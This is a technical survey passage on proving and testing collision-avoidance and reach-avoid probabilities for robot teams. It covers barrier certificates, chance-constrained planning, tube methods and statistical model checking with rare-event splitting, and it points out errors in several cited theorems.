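The hovering drone showed how much a bound can improve if the function changes with the number of steps left. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, do the same for reach-avoid problems with a deadline. They look for one polynomial $R_i$ for each number $i$ of steps left. Apart from small allowances for error, $R_i$ is at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on unsafe states, $R_0$ is at most 0 on safe states outside the target, and

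$$R_i(x)\le\mathbb E[R_{i-1}(x')\mid x].$$

These are the conditions of the backward recursion with "equal" relaxed to "at most", so $R_i$ never exceeds the true value function. The final bound subtracts the sum of the allowances over all steps.

Many low-degree functions are often easier to find than one high-degree function. On a problem with 50 steps, an earlier method with a single function proved 0.61 at degree 18. The time-varying method proved 0.78 at degree 6. Results for larger systems were:

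| System | Coordinates | Deadline | Degree | Proven | Simulated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating contraction | 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 58 s |
| Two rooms' temperatures | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 8 min |
| Linearised aircraft | 3 | 30 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 19 min |
| Three rooms' temperatures | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 100 min |

The "proven" column assumes that the conditions cover every state the noise can reach, which for Gaussian noise is the whole space. In the one-dimensional test, the target is the interval from 0.7 to 1.0 and the unsafe set is the interval from 3.0 to 3.3. The noise can push the system below 0.7, where the polynomial has no upper limit. A large value there raises the average on the right-hand side even though no run has succeeded, so the theorem doesn't support the bounds of 0.98 and above for that system.

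The same paper has a version with one function for all steps, but its theorem is wrong. For a robot that never moves, a function that is 1 at the start and falls to 0 before the unsafe set satisfies all the conditions, so the theorem would prove that the robot arrives with certainty. The induction fails at the deadline because no condition requires the function to be low at safe states where the robot has run out of time without arriving. Mazouz and colleagues report that this version gives a lower bound of 0.96 on a problem where the polynomial form of Žikelić and colleagues' certificate gives 0.17. This comparison is not very informative, since only the older certificate requires progress.

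### One function for a team, or several

The simplest approach for a team is to use a single function of the joint state and count collisions as unsafe states. All the proofs above still hold. The robots may react to one another in any way, and a gust may hit them all at once, because the average is over the joint noise. But none of the systems in the table has more than three coordinates, and even two planar robots with momentum need more than that.

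A function for each pair is much smaller, especially if it depends only on the distance between the two robots. Suppose ten drones hover in a row, 3 metres apart, for ten steps. Each drifts along the row with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 metres per step, and two drones collide when they are within 1 metre. For a gap $d$ and $i$ steps left, use

$$B(d,i)=e^{10(1-d)+i}.$$

For two robots with gap $d$ and $k$ steps left, the function $e^{-10d+k}$ is at least 1 if they collide. It doesn't rise on average, because the noise in the gap has variance 0.02 and so multiplies the average of $e^{-10d}$ by exactly $e$ per step, while the drop in $k$ divides by $e$. Neighbours start with a gap of 2 and 10 steps left, so their collision probability is at most $e^{-20+10}=0.000045$. There are nine pairs of neighbours, and the other pairs add a negligible amount, so by the union bound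 the probability of any collision in the team is at most 0.00041.

If robots react to one another, each pair's condition must hold no matter where the other robots are. One robot may also have to satisfy several conditions at once, and these can conflict. For example, a robot between two others in a narrow aisle can't move away from both.

Another approach gives each robot a function $h_i$ of its own state and limits how much the robots disturb one another. For two robots, suppose

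$$\mathbb E[h_1']\le 0.8\,h_1+0.3\,h_2,\qquad \mathbb E[h_2']\le 0.8\,h_2+0.1\,h_1.$$

Either function can rise on average when the other is high, but $h_1+1.5\,h_2$ can't, because its average next value is at most $0.95\,h_1+1.5\,h_2$. Suitable weights exist because the product of the two influences, $0.3\times0.1=0.03$, is no larger than the product of the two recovery rates, $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. This is a small-gain condition. If the second influence were 0.2 instead of 0.1, no weights would work. For larger teams, the condition involves a matrix with one row per robot, so checking it takes little computation even when the joint state is huge.

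Small-gain conditions suit requirements on single robots, such as "every robot stays in its lane even if its neighbours push it", but they suit collision avoidance badly. Suppose robots A and B start at the left and right ends of an aisle and must swap places. A certificate of the form $h_A(x_A)+h_B(x_B)$ must be at least 1 whenever both robots are in the same place, including at either end of the aisle. Adding the inequalities for the two ends gives a total of at least 2 for the certificate's value at the start plus its value after the swap. If it starts at 0.05, it is at least 1.95 after the swap. By Ville's inequality, the team then completes the swap with probability at most 0.05, so such a certificate exists only for robots that almost never swap. Letting the functions change over time can avoid this, but it amounts to giving each robot a schedule for every place.

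### Time to collision as a barrier

*A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* builds pairwise barriers from time instead of distance. For robots $i$ and $j$, let $\tau_{ij}$ be the time until they would collide, and let $\tau_c$ be the time a robot needs for an emergency manoeuvre. The barrier is

$$B_{ij}=e^{\tau_c-\tau_{ij}},$$

which reaches 1 when the time left falls to $\tau_c$. If $\tau_c$ is 5 seconds and a collision is 8 seconds away, the barrier is 0.05. To find $\tau_{ij}$, the method assumes the worst case, in which one robot carries on without reacting while the other chases it as fast as it can. A small neural network approximates this time, because computing it exactly is too slow for a controller.

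Motion is continuous here, so the condition concerns the average rate of change of $B_{ij}$, which must be at most $\beta-\alpha B_{ij}$. If $\alpha\ge\beta$, $\alpha>0$ and the barrier starts at $b$ or less, the pair's time to collision ever falls to $\tau_c$ within a mission of length $T$ with probability at most

$$\rho=1-(1-b)\,e^{-\beta T}.$$

The theorem adds these risks over all pairs. It assumes that the controller satisfies every pair's condition at every moment, and it doesn't account for the neural network's errors.

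In the planar test, one agent moved along a line that a second agent crossed at constant speed. The first could only speed up or slow down. Four controllers used barriers with the same settings, which should have kept the probability of safety above 0.75. In 1,000 simulated runs each, the results were:

| Barrier based on | Stayed safe | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case time to collision | 0.918 | 0.630 |
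| Collision cone | 0.976 | 0.060 |
| Velocity obstacle | 0.783 | 0.043 |
| Predicted future distance | 0.624 | 0.590 |

The last controller fell below 0.75 because its condition was sometimes impossible to satisfy, so the theorem didn't apply. The time-based controller was the only one that was reasonably safe and useful. In a second test, one aircraft had to evade five pursuers with a top speed 50% higher than its own. It had 3.7 collisions per 100 seconds, compared with 16.2 for a distance-based barrier. The conditions were violated almost all the time in this test, so the results compare the controllers but are not evidence for the bound.

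The paper then adds backup manoeuvres. When a pair's time to collision falls to $\tau_c$, both robots switch to an emergency policy. With probability at least $p_B$, this policy avoids a collision and restores the time to collision to at least $2\tau_c$. By a corollary, the team's collision probability is then at most $(1-p_B)\sum\rho_{ij}$.

The corollary doesn't hold if a pair of robots needs the backup more than once. The proof uses $1-p_B$, the failure probability of a single manoeuvre, as an upper bound on the probability that at least one backup manoeuvre fails. With $p_B=0.99$, at least one of twenty independent manoeuvres fails with probability 0.18, but the corollary would still use 0.01.

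Counting the activations gives a valid bound for a single pair, provided the other robots don't interfere. After a successful backup, the barrier is at most $e^{-\tau_c}$. The probability of needing the backup again is therefore at most $\rho'=1-(1-e^{-\tau_c})e^{-\beta T}$. Summing over first, second and later activations bounds the collision probability by

$$(1-p_B)\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho'}.$$

With $\beta=0.018$ per second and $\tau_c=5$ seconds, the corollary's figure is too low by a factor of 1.2 for a 10-second mission and 6 for a 100-second mission.

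### Moving obstacles

If other vehicles' paths are known in advance, their positions at each time can be part of the unsafe set. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) gives two ways to do this. The first adds the obstacles' positions to the state, so that a single fixed set describes all collisions and the ordinary barrier theorem applies. This also works for obstacles that move randomly, but three obstacles in the plane add six coordinates to the state. The second keeps only the robot's state and uses a separate barrier for each number of steps left, based on the obstacles' positions at that time.

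The theorem for the separate barriers has an indexing error. The barrier with $i$ steps left applies at time $T-i$, but the printed condition uses the obstacle's position at time $i$. Suppose a robot moves right from cell 0, one cell per step, and an obstacle moves left from cell 4 at the same speed. They meet in cell 2 after two steps. If the deadline is $T=2$, the barrier with no steps left should be high in cell 2. The printed condition makes it high in cell 4, where the obstacle started, so the theorem wrongly certifies that no collision happens. Replacing $i$ with $T-i$ in the obstacle's position corrects the theorem and makes the induction in its proof valid.

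In a team, the other robots' paths are usually random too, so the second method works only if each robot is guaranteed to stay within a tube. That tube then serves as the obstacle for the barrier.

### Two mistaken guarantees

*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) turns a limit on each pair's collision probability into constraints on the robots' commands. A small optimisation then changes the planned commands as little as possible to satisfy them. Like the limits on fractions of a swarm, this limit applies at each instant rather than to the whole mission.

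If two robots have a 1% chance of colliding at each of 100 steps, the probability of a collision during the mission can be anywhere between 1% and 100%. It is 1% if the same runs collide at every step, 63% if the steps are independent, and 100% if each run collides at exactly one step. A limit of 0.01% per step would guarantee at most 1% for the mission. A limit of zero per step would guarantee zero for the mission, and Luo, Sun and Kapoor's method allows that limit when the noise is bounded.

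The other mistake was a theorem in *Control barrier functions for stochastic systems* (Clark, 2021). It stated that a system stays safe with probability 1 if a function $h$, positive on safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set, has an average rate of change of at least $-h$. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem.

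A robot that starts 1 metre from a wall and moves only by Brownian motion shows the problem. If $h$ is its distance from the wall, the average of $h$ doesn't change, so the condition holds. But if the noise has a variance of 1 square metre per second, the robot hits the wall within one second with probability 0.32 and eventually with probability 1. The average stays constant only because a few runs wander very far away.

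Clark and Fan prove that a related condition guarantees safety with probability 1. The condition uses a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and it requires the push away from the edge to grow without limit too. For Brownian noise with standard deviation 0.1 metres over one second, a drift away from the wall of $0.005/x$ metres per second at distance $x$ metres is enough, which is 0.5 metres per second at one centimetre and 5 metres per second at one millimetre. Real motors have a top speed, so if the noise doesn't fade near the wall, the probability of staying safe is below 1 for any controller.

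## Motion planning under a limit on collision probability

Motion planners choose one path for each robot, usually with a feedback rule that steers the robot back when noise pushes it off. They bound the risk only along those paths, which is a smaller problem than finding a certificate that holds over a whole region of states. The bounds come from chance constraints, each of which limits the probability of one event, such as a collision between robots 3 and 7 at step 20. An optimiser then looks for the plan that best meets its objective while satisfying all the constraints. For six drones, a desktop computer can do this ten times a second.

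### From a disc to a half-plane

Suppose the positions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of robots $i$ and $j$ have Gaussian errors around the planned positions $\bar p_i$ and $\bar p_j$, and the robots collide when their centres are closer than $\rho$, the sum of their radii. To avoid a collision, the relative position $p_i-p_j$ must stay outside a disc of radius $\rho$. The probability that a Gaussian lands in a disc has no simple formula. The safe plans also don't form a convex set, because passing on the left and passing on the right may both be safe while the average of the two plans leads to a head-on collision.

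Replacing the disc with a half-plane that contains it removes both difficulties. Take any unit vector $n$. If the robots collide, then $n\cdot(p_i-p_j)\le\rho$. This projection is a single Gaussian number, so for independent errors with covariances $\Sigma_i$ and $\Sigma_j$,

$$\Pr[\text{collision}]\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho-n\cdot(\bar p_i-\bar p_j)}{\sigma_n}\right),\qquad \sigma_n^2=n^{\top}(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)\,n.$$

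The right-hand side is at most $\beta$ exactly when

$$n\cdot(\bar p_i-\bar p_j)\;\ge\;\rho+\sigma_n\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta).$$

The condition on the planned positions is linear and requires them to be separated by at least the robots' combined radius plus a margin, which grows as the noise increases and as the limit on collision probability gets stricter.

If each robot's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in every direction and the combined radius is 0.5 metres, then $\sigma_n=0.141$. For a risk limit of 0.1% at one step, $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)=3.09$, so the centres must be at least $0.5+0.437=0.94$ metres apart. The actual collision probability at that distance is about 0.07%, so the half-plane approximation is only slightly conservative here.

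The larger drawback is that the planner has to pick $n$ beforehand, which also fixes the side on which the robots pass each other. In *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023) set $n$ to the direction from one drone's predicted position to the other's in an earlier rough plan. If that plan sends two drones past each other on the wrong side, the optimiser can't correct it.

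The margin also depends on feedback. If wind pushes each robot by 0.05 metres per step and nothing corrects the error, the error grows to 0.35 metres after 50 steps, and a 0.1% limit requires 2.05 metres between centres. If each robot corrects half of its error at every step, the error settles at 0.058 metres and 0.75 metres between centres is enough. With fixed feedback gains, a program can compute all the variances before planning starts. If the optimiser also chooses the gains, the variances become unknowns and the condition above is no longer linear.

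### Sharing out the risk over a mission

Limiting each pair of robots to a 0.1% collision probability per step does not ensure a useful limit for a whole mission. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so a 50-step mission has 2,250 combinations of a pair and a step. The union bound, which earlier sections used to add up the risks of pairs, gives a bound of $2{,}250\times0.1\%=225\%$ for the mission, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

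Splitting a 1% limit on the mission's collision risk evenly across pairs of robots and time steps allows each pair a risk of 0.00044% per step. The robots' centres must then be 1.13 metres apart, compared with 0.94 metres under a limit 225 times looser. The difference is only 19 centimetres because the tail of a Gaussian falls off so fast.

The 1.13-metre spacing relies on the errors being Gaussian out to 4.4 standard deviations. Suppose one step in 1,000 brings a gust that makes the errors five times as large. The overall standard deviation rises by only 1.2%, which hardly any calibration would detect, but the risk at 1.13 metres becomes more than 40 times the allowance. Safaoui and colleagues point out that the planner can replace $\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta)$ with $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, the factor from Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and the variance. The spacing for the 1%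 mission is then about 68 metres.

An even split also wastes allowance on robots that are far apart. Suppose the two robots are close together in only 100 of the 2,250 combinations and at least 1.5 metres apart in the rest. At that distance the risk per step is below one in a trillion, so the 100 close combinations can share practically the whole 1%. Each gets 0.01%, which reduces the required spacing from 1.13 to 1.03 metres.

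A planner can find such a split iteratively. It starts from an even split, solves the problem, moves unused allowance from loose constraints to tight ones and solves again. The previous plan still satisfies the new limits, so the objective value never rises. The planner can also optimise the allowances and the plan together. With the directions and variances fixed, this joint problem stays convex, since $\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta)$ is convex for $\beta < 0.5$.

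Adding the collision risks of each step overcounts when the same runs collide at many steps, as in the earlier example of a 1% risk at each of 100 steps. For two robots standing 1 metre apart for 50 steps, the half-plane bound gives about 0.02% per step and 1.02% in total. If the errors come from a constant calibration offset, the true risk over all 50 steps is at most the per-step bound. If the errors are independent from step to step, the sum is almost exact.

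When errors are Gaussian, however, the overcounting adds little to the required spacing. Even if a better method removed the whole factor of 50 from the ten-robot mission, the spacing would only fall from 1.13 to 1.00 metres.

### Tubes around a nominal path

Instead of limiting each collision separately, a planner can limit the chance that any robot strays far from its path. Vlahakis and colleagues, whose tubes came up earlier as promises to stay in a region, split each robot's state into a planned part without noise and an error $e$. Feedback with gain $K$ acts on the error, so for linear motion

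$$e(t+1)=(A+BK)\,e(t)+w(t),$$

where $w$ is the disturbance and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the robot. The plan doesn't appear in this equation, so a program can compute beforehand a sequence of sets that contains the error with the required probability. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks every target by the size of these sets, and looks for a noise-free path that meets the stricter conditions.

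The method's risk allowance covers only the chance that a robot leaves its tube, so adding 20 obstacles or another target uses no more of it. In the pairwise approach, every new obstacle adds a constraint for each robot and step. Tubes take up more room, though. In the earlier example with ten robots, 50 steps and a 1% allowance, each robot needs a disc of radius 0.465 metres, and the robots' centres must be at least 1.43 metres apart instead of 1.13 to keep the discs from colliding. The extra 30 centimetres allow for both robots drifting straight towards each other at once.

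Tubes still require a union bound over time. Vlahakis and colleagues apply it to each robot's path and then multiply the resulting bounds, since the robots are independent. Their example has ten robots, 100 steps and a required probability of 0.7, so each robot must stay in its tube with probability 0.965, which takes a probability of 0.99965 at every step. The formula given earlier, which multiplies over robots first, would give a bound of only 0.65 from the same sets.

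Each of the ten agents in the example has to avoid three obstacles, visit one region between steps 10 and 50 and another between steps 70 and 100, and come within distance 1 of certain partners at least once. No condition forbids collisions between agents. Solving for all ten paths at once took 2.5 hours, while having the agents improve their paths in turn, with their partners' paths held fixed, took under six minutes. In simulations with noise, fewer than 30% of runs broke a condition.

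The printed noise covariance of 0.05 can't be right. With it, the tubes grow to a radius of 1.78, so two partners may end up 3.6 further apart than planned, and no plan could guarantee that they stay within a distance of 1. If 0.05 is instead the standard deviation, the radius is 0.40 and the example works. The tubes are also wider than necessary. They allow for the worst disturbances at every step in a row, but the proof only needs the error at each step to lie in its set with the stated probability. For Gaussian noise, sets built directly from the error's variance would be 1.7 times narrower in this example and still guarantee the same probability of 0.7.

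### Obstacles that move at random

People, forklifts and other firms' robots don't follow the team's plan. A forward reach set contains every place where such an obstacle may be after a given number of steps. In *Computation of forward stochastic reach sets*, HomChaudhuri, Vinod and Oishi (2016) compute this set and the probability of each place in it. Their method handles obstacles that have no controller or a known one, so it would also cover a teammate with a fixed local policy. At every step, it adds each possible displacement to each possible position and multiplies their probabilities.

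Suppose a forklift 2 metres long moves 1, 2 or 3 metres along an aisle in each step, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. After two steps, its centre has moved 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 metres, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. A robot that must avoid every place where the forklift could be has to stay out of the stretch from 1 to 7 metres. If the robot accepts a collision risk of 10%, it only has to avoid the stretch from 2 to 6 metres, because the forklift covers the first metre of the longer stretch with probability 1/16, and the last metre with the same probability.

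With a limit of 40%, the robot must avoid the stretch from 3 to 5 metres, even though no single position of the forklift has a probability above 37.5%. The forklift covers each point in that stretch from two of its possible positions, whose probabilities add up to 62.5%. In general, the set to avoid consists of the overlaps between copies of the obstacle, placed at its possible positions, whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. If the obstacle is convex, every overlap is too, so the set is a union of convex pieces.

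Avoiding convex pieces can be encoded with integer variables. The robot must be on the outer side of at least one edge of each piece, and a binary variable for each edge indicates which one. The optimiser chooses the side, whereas the half-plane method fixes it in advance, but the number of binary variables grows with the number of pieces and time steps.

With several obstacles, the exact set can be written as a union of convex sets, although HomChaudhuri and colleagues state that in general it can't. Expanding the intersections of unions in their formula into unions of intersections gives this form, but the number of pieces may be enormous. Their remedy is still sensible. They divide the allowed risk equally among the obstacles and avoid each obstacle's own set, which is safe by the union bound.

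In their test, a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second in each direction crosses the paths of several obstacles that move at almost 1.5 metres per second on average. A planner that avoids every place the obstacles could reach runs out of feasible plans after about 1.8 seconds. With a 4.5% limit on collision probability, the planner finds a plan at all 50 steps, and each computation takes about 0.04 seconds. They show results for only one starting arrangement. The limit applies to each step separately, so the union bound over 50 steps again adds up to 225%.

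### A learned drone policy behind a filter

Safaoui and colleagues use the half-plane constraints to make a learned planner safer. They train a neural network by trial and error, without noise or other drones, to fly one drone past fixed obstacles to its target. Training takes about 11 hours per target, and adding drones doesn't require retraining.

In flight, the system repeats four steps every tenth of a second:

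1. It runs the network forward for each drone to predict the next ten steps.
2. It uses the predicted positions to choose a half-plane for every pair of drones and for every drone and obstacle.
3. It solves a quadratic program for the smallest change to the network's commands that meets all the spacing constraints.
4. It applies the first command and discards the rest.

Six small quadrotors flying at the same height in a 3-metre arena with seven obstacles reached their targets without colliding. Setting up and solving the program took 0.05 seconds on average and at most 0.06. When a simple controller that heads straight for the target replaced the network, the filter still prevented collisions, but one drone typically got stuck between two obstacles.

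The filter also made the difference in simulation less clear than it appears from the headline figures. Over 100 runs, the full method succeeded in 99 and an optimiser without the network succeeded in 55. However, the full method includes extra constraints on the last predicted state, and the optimiser failed in every run when it had them too. When neither method used these constraints, the full method succeeded in 92 runs and the optimiser in 55. The optimiser's successful runs were faster, with a median of 150 steps against 236 for the full method.

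None of these success rates comes from the chance constraints, which limit the probability of each event separately at each step. The constraints allow a 1% risk per ten-step plan, or 0.1% per step, for each possible collision between two drones or between a drone and an obstacle, and for each drone leaving the arena. With six drones and seven obstacles, there are 63 such events, so the union bound on the probability that any of them happens is 6.3% per step, which adds up to more than 100% after 16 steps. The evidence for whole flights is therefore experimental.

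### When nobody knows the distribution

The distribution of an obstacle's motion is rarely known. A distributionally robust planner estimates it from observations and requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set around the estimate, called an ambiguity set. The 2025 paper *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, which allocates space to keep robots apart, builds this set from several typical movements, each with an uncertain mean, variance and frequency.

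The planner limits the collision probability indirectly by limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome over the worst few percent of cases. If that average is on the safe side of the half-plane, the obstacle crosses it in at most that percentage of cases. This condition is stricter than a plain probability limit, but the planner can check it over the entire ambiguity set with a semidefinite program.

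The guarantee for one step and one obstacle is the product of two numbers. One is the confidence $\alpha_\ell$ that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, and the other is the probability $\alpha^u$ of avoiding the obstacle if it does. Over $T$ steps and all obstacles, the theorem gives

$$\prod_{\ell}\left(\alpha_\ell\,\alpha^u\right)^{T}.$$

The experiments use a product of 0.95 for one step. The guaranteed probability of avoiding collisions is therefore about 0.60 over ten steps, 0.08 over 50, 0.006 over 100, and $5\times10^{-23}$ over the 1,000 steps of the first simulation.

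Requiring a higher probability at each step increases the robot's cost. A guarantee of 0.9 over 1,000 steps allows a risk of only about 0.01% per step. In a test where the two factors had a product of 0.8, the robot's cost was 6.2 when the factors were equal and 34.2 when $\alpha^u$ rose to 0.988. As $\alpha^u$ approaches 1, the robot has to avoid every place the obstacle could reach.

Raising to the power $T$ is also harder to justify for the confidence than for the avoidance probability. An obstacle's next move doesn't depend on the past, so the avoidance probabilities multiply. But the ambiguity sets at steps 40 and 41, for example, share nearly all their data, so the confidence in each set doesn't by itself establish that all the sets are correct with probability at least $\alpha_\ell^T$. A union bound over the steps would be valid despite this overlap.

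In simulations, the robots avoided collisions more often when they shared observations. Three robots met two moving obstacles, and a wall hid one of them from the robot that had to avoid it. The obstacles moved far more erratically than in the recorded data. The team avoided all collisions in 46.4% of 500 runs when it used only the recorded data, in 68.8% when each robot learned by itself, and in 97.6% when the robots shared what they had learned. The theorem doesn't cover this test because it assumes that the distribution never changes.

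The robots move without noise in this model, so the guarantee that they never hit one another doesn't extend to robots with noisy motion. Computation also takes longer than the 0.1 seconds in which the controller is supposed to act. With ten typical movements per obstacle, the setting the paper recommends, a step took 0.13 seconds for the quadrotors and 0.35 seconds for the vehicles.

### Arrival, replanning and the best plan

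Most of these planners treat arrival as an objective. Safaoui and colleagues reward the network for reaching the target, and the 2025 controller penalises distance from a reference path, but neither limits the probability of arriving late. In tests of the filtered planner, single drones deadlocked from fewer than 2% of starting positions, and while hovering they satisfied every chance constraint without reaching the target.

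Constraining each robot's final position can fill this gap. Suppose each of the ten robots must end within 0.3 metres of its target's centre along both axes, with the same error of 0.1 metres. A robot whose planned stopping point is the centre misses its target with probability at most 0.54%. If the collision risk is at most 1%, the union bound gives the team a reach-avoid probability of at least $1-0.01-0.054=0.936$. Vlahakis and colleagues include arrival from the start, so their probability of 0.7 covers the visits to both regions.

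A plan made at the start with a 1% limit on collision probability guarantees a risk of at most 1% if the robots follow it to the end. If the planner instead makes a new plan at each step with a new 1% limit, each plan may put almost all of its allowed risk on the next step, and the total risk over 50 steps could be nearly 40%. The planner can avoid this by subtracting the risk already taken from the original limit each time it replans.

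Replanning also requires that a feasible plan exists. If a gust pushes two robots to within 0.9 metres of each other and the constraint requires 1.13, the optimisation problem has no solution and the robots need a fallback, such as braking. A planner is recursively feasible if a solution now guarantees one at the next step. The 2025 controller achieves recursive feasibility by keeping the old half-plane whenever a new one would cut off the path a robot has already committed to. This works because its robots follow their plans exactly and each plan ends in a place that no obstacle can reach.

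Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no such rule can cover every disturbance. As an approximation, Safaoui and colleagues require that the drones could avoid collisions forever from the last predicted state if all noise stopped, with up to a 10% chance of error for each constraint. This requirement raised the number of successful runs from 92 to 99 out of 100.

A failed search doesn't prove that the task is impossible. If two lanes are 1.05 metres apart, the ten-robot planner with an even split finds no plan, although the uneven split needs only 1.03 metres. A successful search doesn't give the best probability either, because a planner that minimises time or energy will use up all the risk it is allowed. Lowering the limit until the search fails finds the best bound within that family of plans, but other policies may do better. In the passage example with a deadline of six, the timetable that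 lets A try at every step and B from step 3 succeeds with probability 0.972. Robots that react to each other reach 0.989, but a planner that compares only timetables can't find their policy.

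## Simulation tests and monitoring in operation

The filtered drone planner succeeded in 99 of 100 simulated flights, although its chance constraints gave no useful bound for a whole flight. In statistical model checking, engineers fix the policy, simulate the whole team many times with random noise, and use the number of successes to compute an interval that contains the true reach-avoid probability with a stated confidence. For 99 successes in 100 independent runs, the 95% interval is 0.945 to 0.9997.

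### How many runs it takes

Let $p$ be the true success probability and $\hat p$ the fraction of successes in $n$ independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\,\bigr]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

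Keeping the error to at most 0.005 with 95% confidence therefore requires $3.689/0.00005$, or about 74,000 runs. Halving the error quadruples this number, and raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles it.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary for reliable teams because it must also cover $p=0.5$, where the number of successes varies most. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues used for their learned abstractions, always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. In the passage example with a deadline of six, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9889. If 28 of 2,500 simulated runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.984 to 0.993, already within 0.005 of the observed success fraction.

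Many textbook confidence intervals are unsafe here. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) points out that some fall below their stated confidence when there are few samples, and that others reach it only on average over all values of $p$. The most familiar interval, the observed fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width after a test with no collisions, as if collisions were impossible.

Collision-free test runs support an upper limit on the collision probability. If each run has collision probability $q$, the probability that $n$ runs are all collision-free is $(1-q)^n$. For $q=0.001$ this falls to 5% at $n=2{,}995$, so about 3,000 collision-free runs support a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million runs. With real ten-minute missions, the first test takes three weeks of continuous operation and the second 57 years.

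Engineers have to choose the number of runs beforehand. Suppose they plan 3,000 runs and see one collision. A test that allows one collision needs about 4,750 runs, so they might continue to that number and pass the team if no more collisions occur. If the true collision probability is 0.1%, this procedure passes the team with probability 7.6% instead of 5%. Confidence sequences avoid this problem. They are series of intervals that all contain the true collision probability at once with the stated confidence, so engineers can stop at any time.

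### Team size and the choice of policy

Each run either succeeds or fails, however many robots take part, so the formula for $n$ does not depend on the number of robots or joint states. Simulating ten robots for 100 steps in each of 74,000 runs requires 74 million robot moves and about 330 million distance checks. A compiled program finishes these in minutes, even though the same robots on 40 cells have $10^{16}$ joint states. Simulation can also include neural-network policies, continuous motion and gusts that hit every robot. Farooq and Iqbal used it to check their pair sums for drones.

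The result applies to one fixed policy, though. Suppose engineers test 1,000 policies with 1,000 runs each, and every policy has a true success probability of 0.9. The policy with the most successes will succeed in about 93% of its runs, and its 95% lower bound will be about 0.916, which is above the true probability. Testing that policy again with fresh runs gives a valid bound. So does dividing the 5% error probability among all the candidates, which raises the number of runs Hoeffding's inequality requires per policy from 74,000 to only 212,000.

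The main obstacle is the number of policies. In the earlier example, a single robot on 40 cells already had about $10^{361}$ of them. If engineers divided the 5% among all of them, 17 million runs per policy would be enough, but nobody can simulate $10^{361}$ policies. Dynamic programming avoids this by comparing actions state by state, but it has to do so over the joint state space.

Some planners therefore combine simulation with a search method. In *Probabilistic Mission Planning and Analysis for Multi-agent Systems*, Gu, Enoiu and colleagues plan for trucks and wheel loaders in an autonomous quarry, where task times vary and pedestrians appear unpredictably. The statistical model checker UPPAAL SMC produces random runs, and the Q-learning algorithm uses these runs to estimate the value of each action in each state. The model checker then simulates the team following the resulting plan.

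According to Gu and colleagues, the plans are optimal under the score they chose if there is enough simulated data. A run that finishes early scores the square of the time left, and every failed run gets the same negative score. If the time limit were 10 hours and a failure scored −10, a plan that finishes in 2 hours with probability 0.8 would average 49, while a plan that finishes in 5 hours with probability 0.99 would average 25. The first plan would be chosen even though it fails twenty times as often.

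### Simulating collisions that almost never happen

For a risk of one in ten million, splitting is far cheaper than plain simulation. The engineer chooses nested sets of joint states $D_1\supset D_2\supset\dots\supset D_m$, each closer to a collision than the last, with $D_m$ the collision itself. The team can reach $D_m$ only by passing through all the others, so

$$\Pr[\text{collision by } T]=\prod_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k,$$

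where $\gamma_k$ is the probability of reaching $D_k$ by time $T$ if the team has reached $D_{k-1}$.

The program simulates many runs until each one enters $D_1$ or runs out of time, and the fraction that enters estimates $\gamma_1$. It then copies the successful runs at random until it has the original number again, and continues each copy with fresh noise towards $D_2$. If each of seven levels has probability 0.1, about 2,000 of 20,000 runs reach each level, even though the full event has probability $10^{-7}$.

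Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) applied this to free flight, a proposed form of air traffic in which aircraft keep themselves apart. Two aircraft start about 250 km apart at the same altitude and fly head-on at 240 metres per second each, for at most 600 seconds. Eight nested sets of states lead to the collision. In the outermost set, the aircraft are predicted to come within a cylinder 5 nautical miles wide in the next eight minutes. In the innermost, they are within a cylinder about 100 metres wide and 40 metres high. The simulation model has up to 336 continuous coordinates and a very large number of combinations of working and failed equipment.

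Ordinary splitting typically gave an estimate of zero from the fourth level on. Almost all the risk comes from rare equipment failures, but the runs the program copied at the early levels had working equipment, so their aircraft avoided each other. Blom and colleagues therefore divided the runs into four groups, according to whether the shared communication system and the first aircraft's decision-making were each working. They kept 5,000 runs in each group and weighted the runs to correct for failures being more common in the sample than in reality.

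Ten repetitions gave a collision probability of $1.9\times10^{-7}$ with a standard deviation of $0.08\times10^{-7}$. Plain simulation would need about 3 billion flights for the same relative spread. Cases where communication was down but decision-making worked accounted for 98.4% of the risk. Making the systems that keep the aircraft apart 100 times more reliable lowered the collision probability by a factor of 100.

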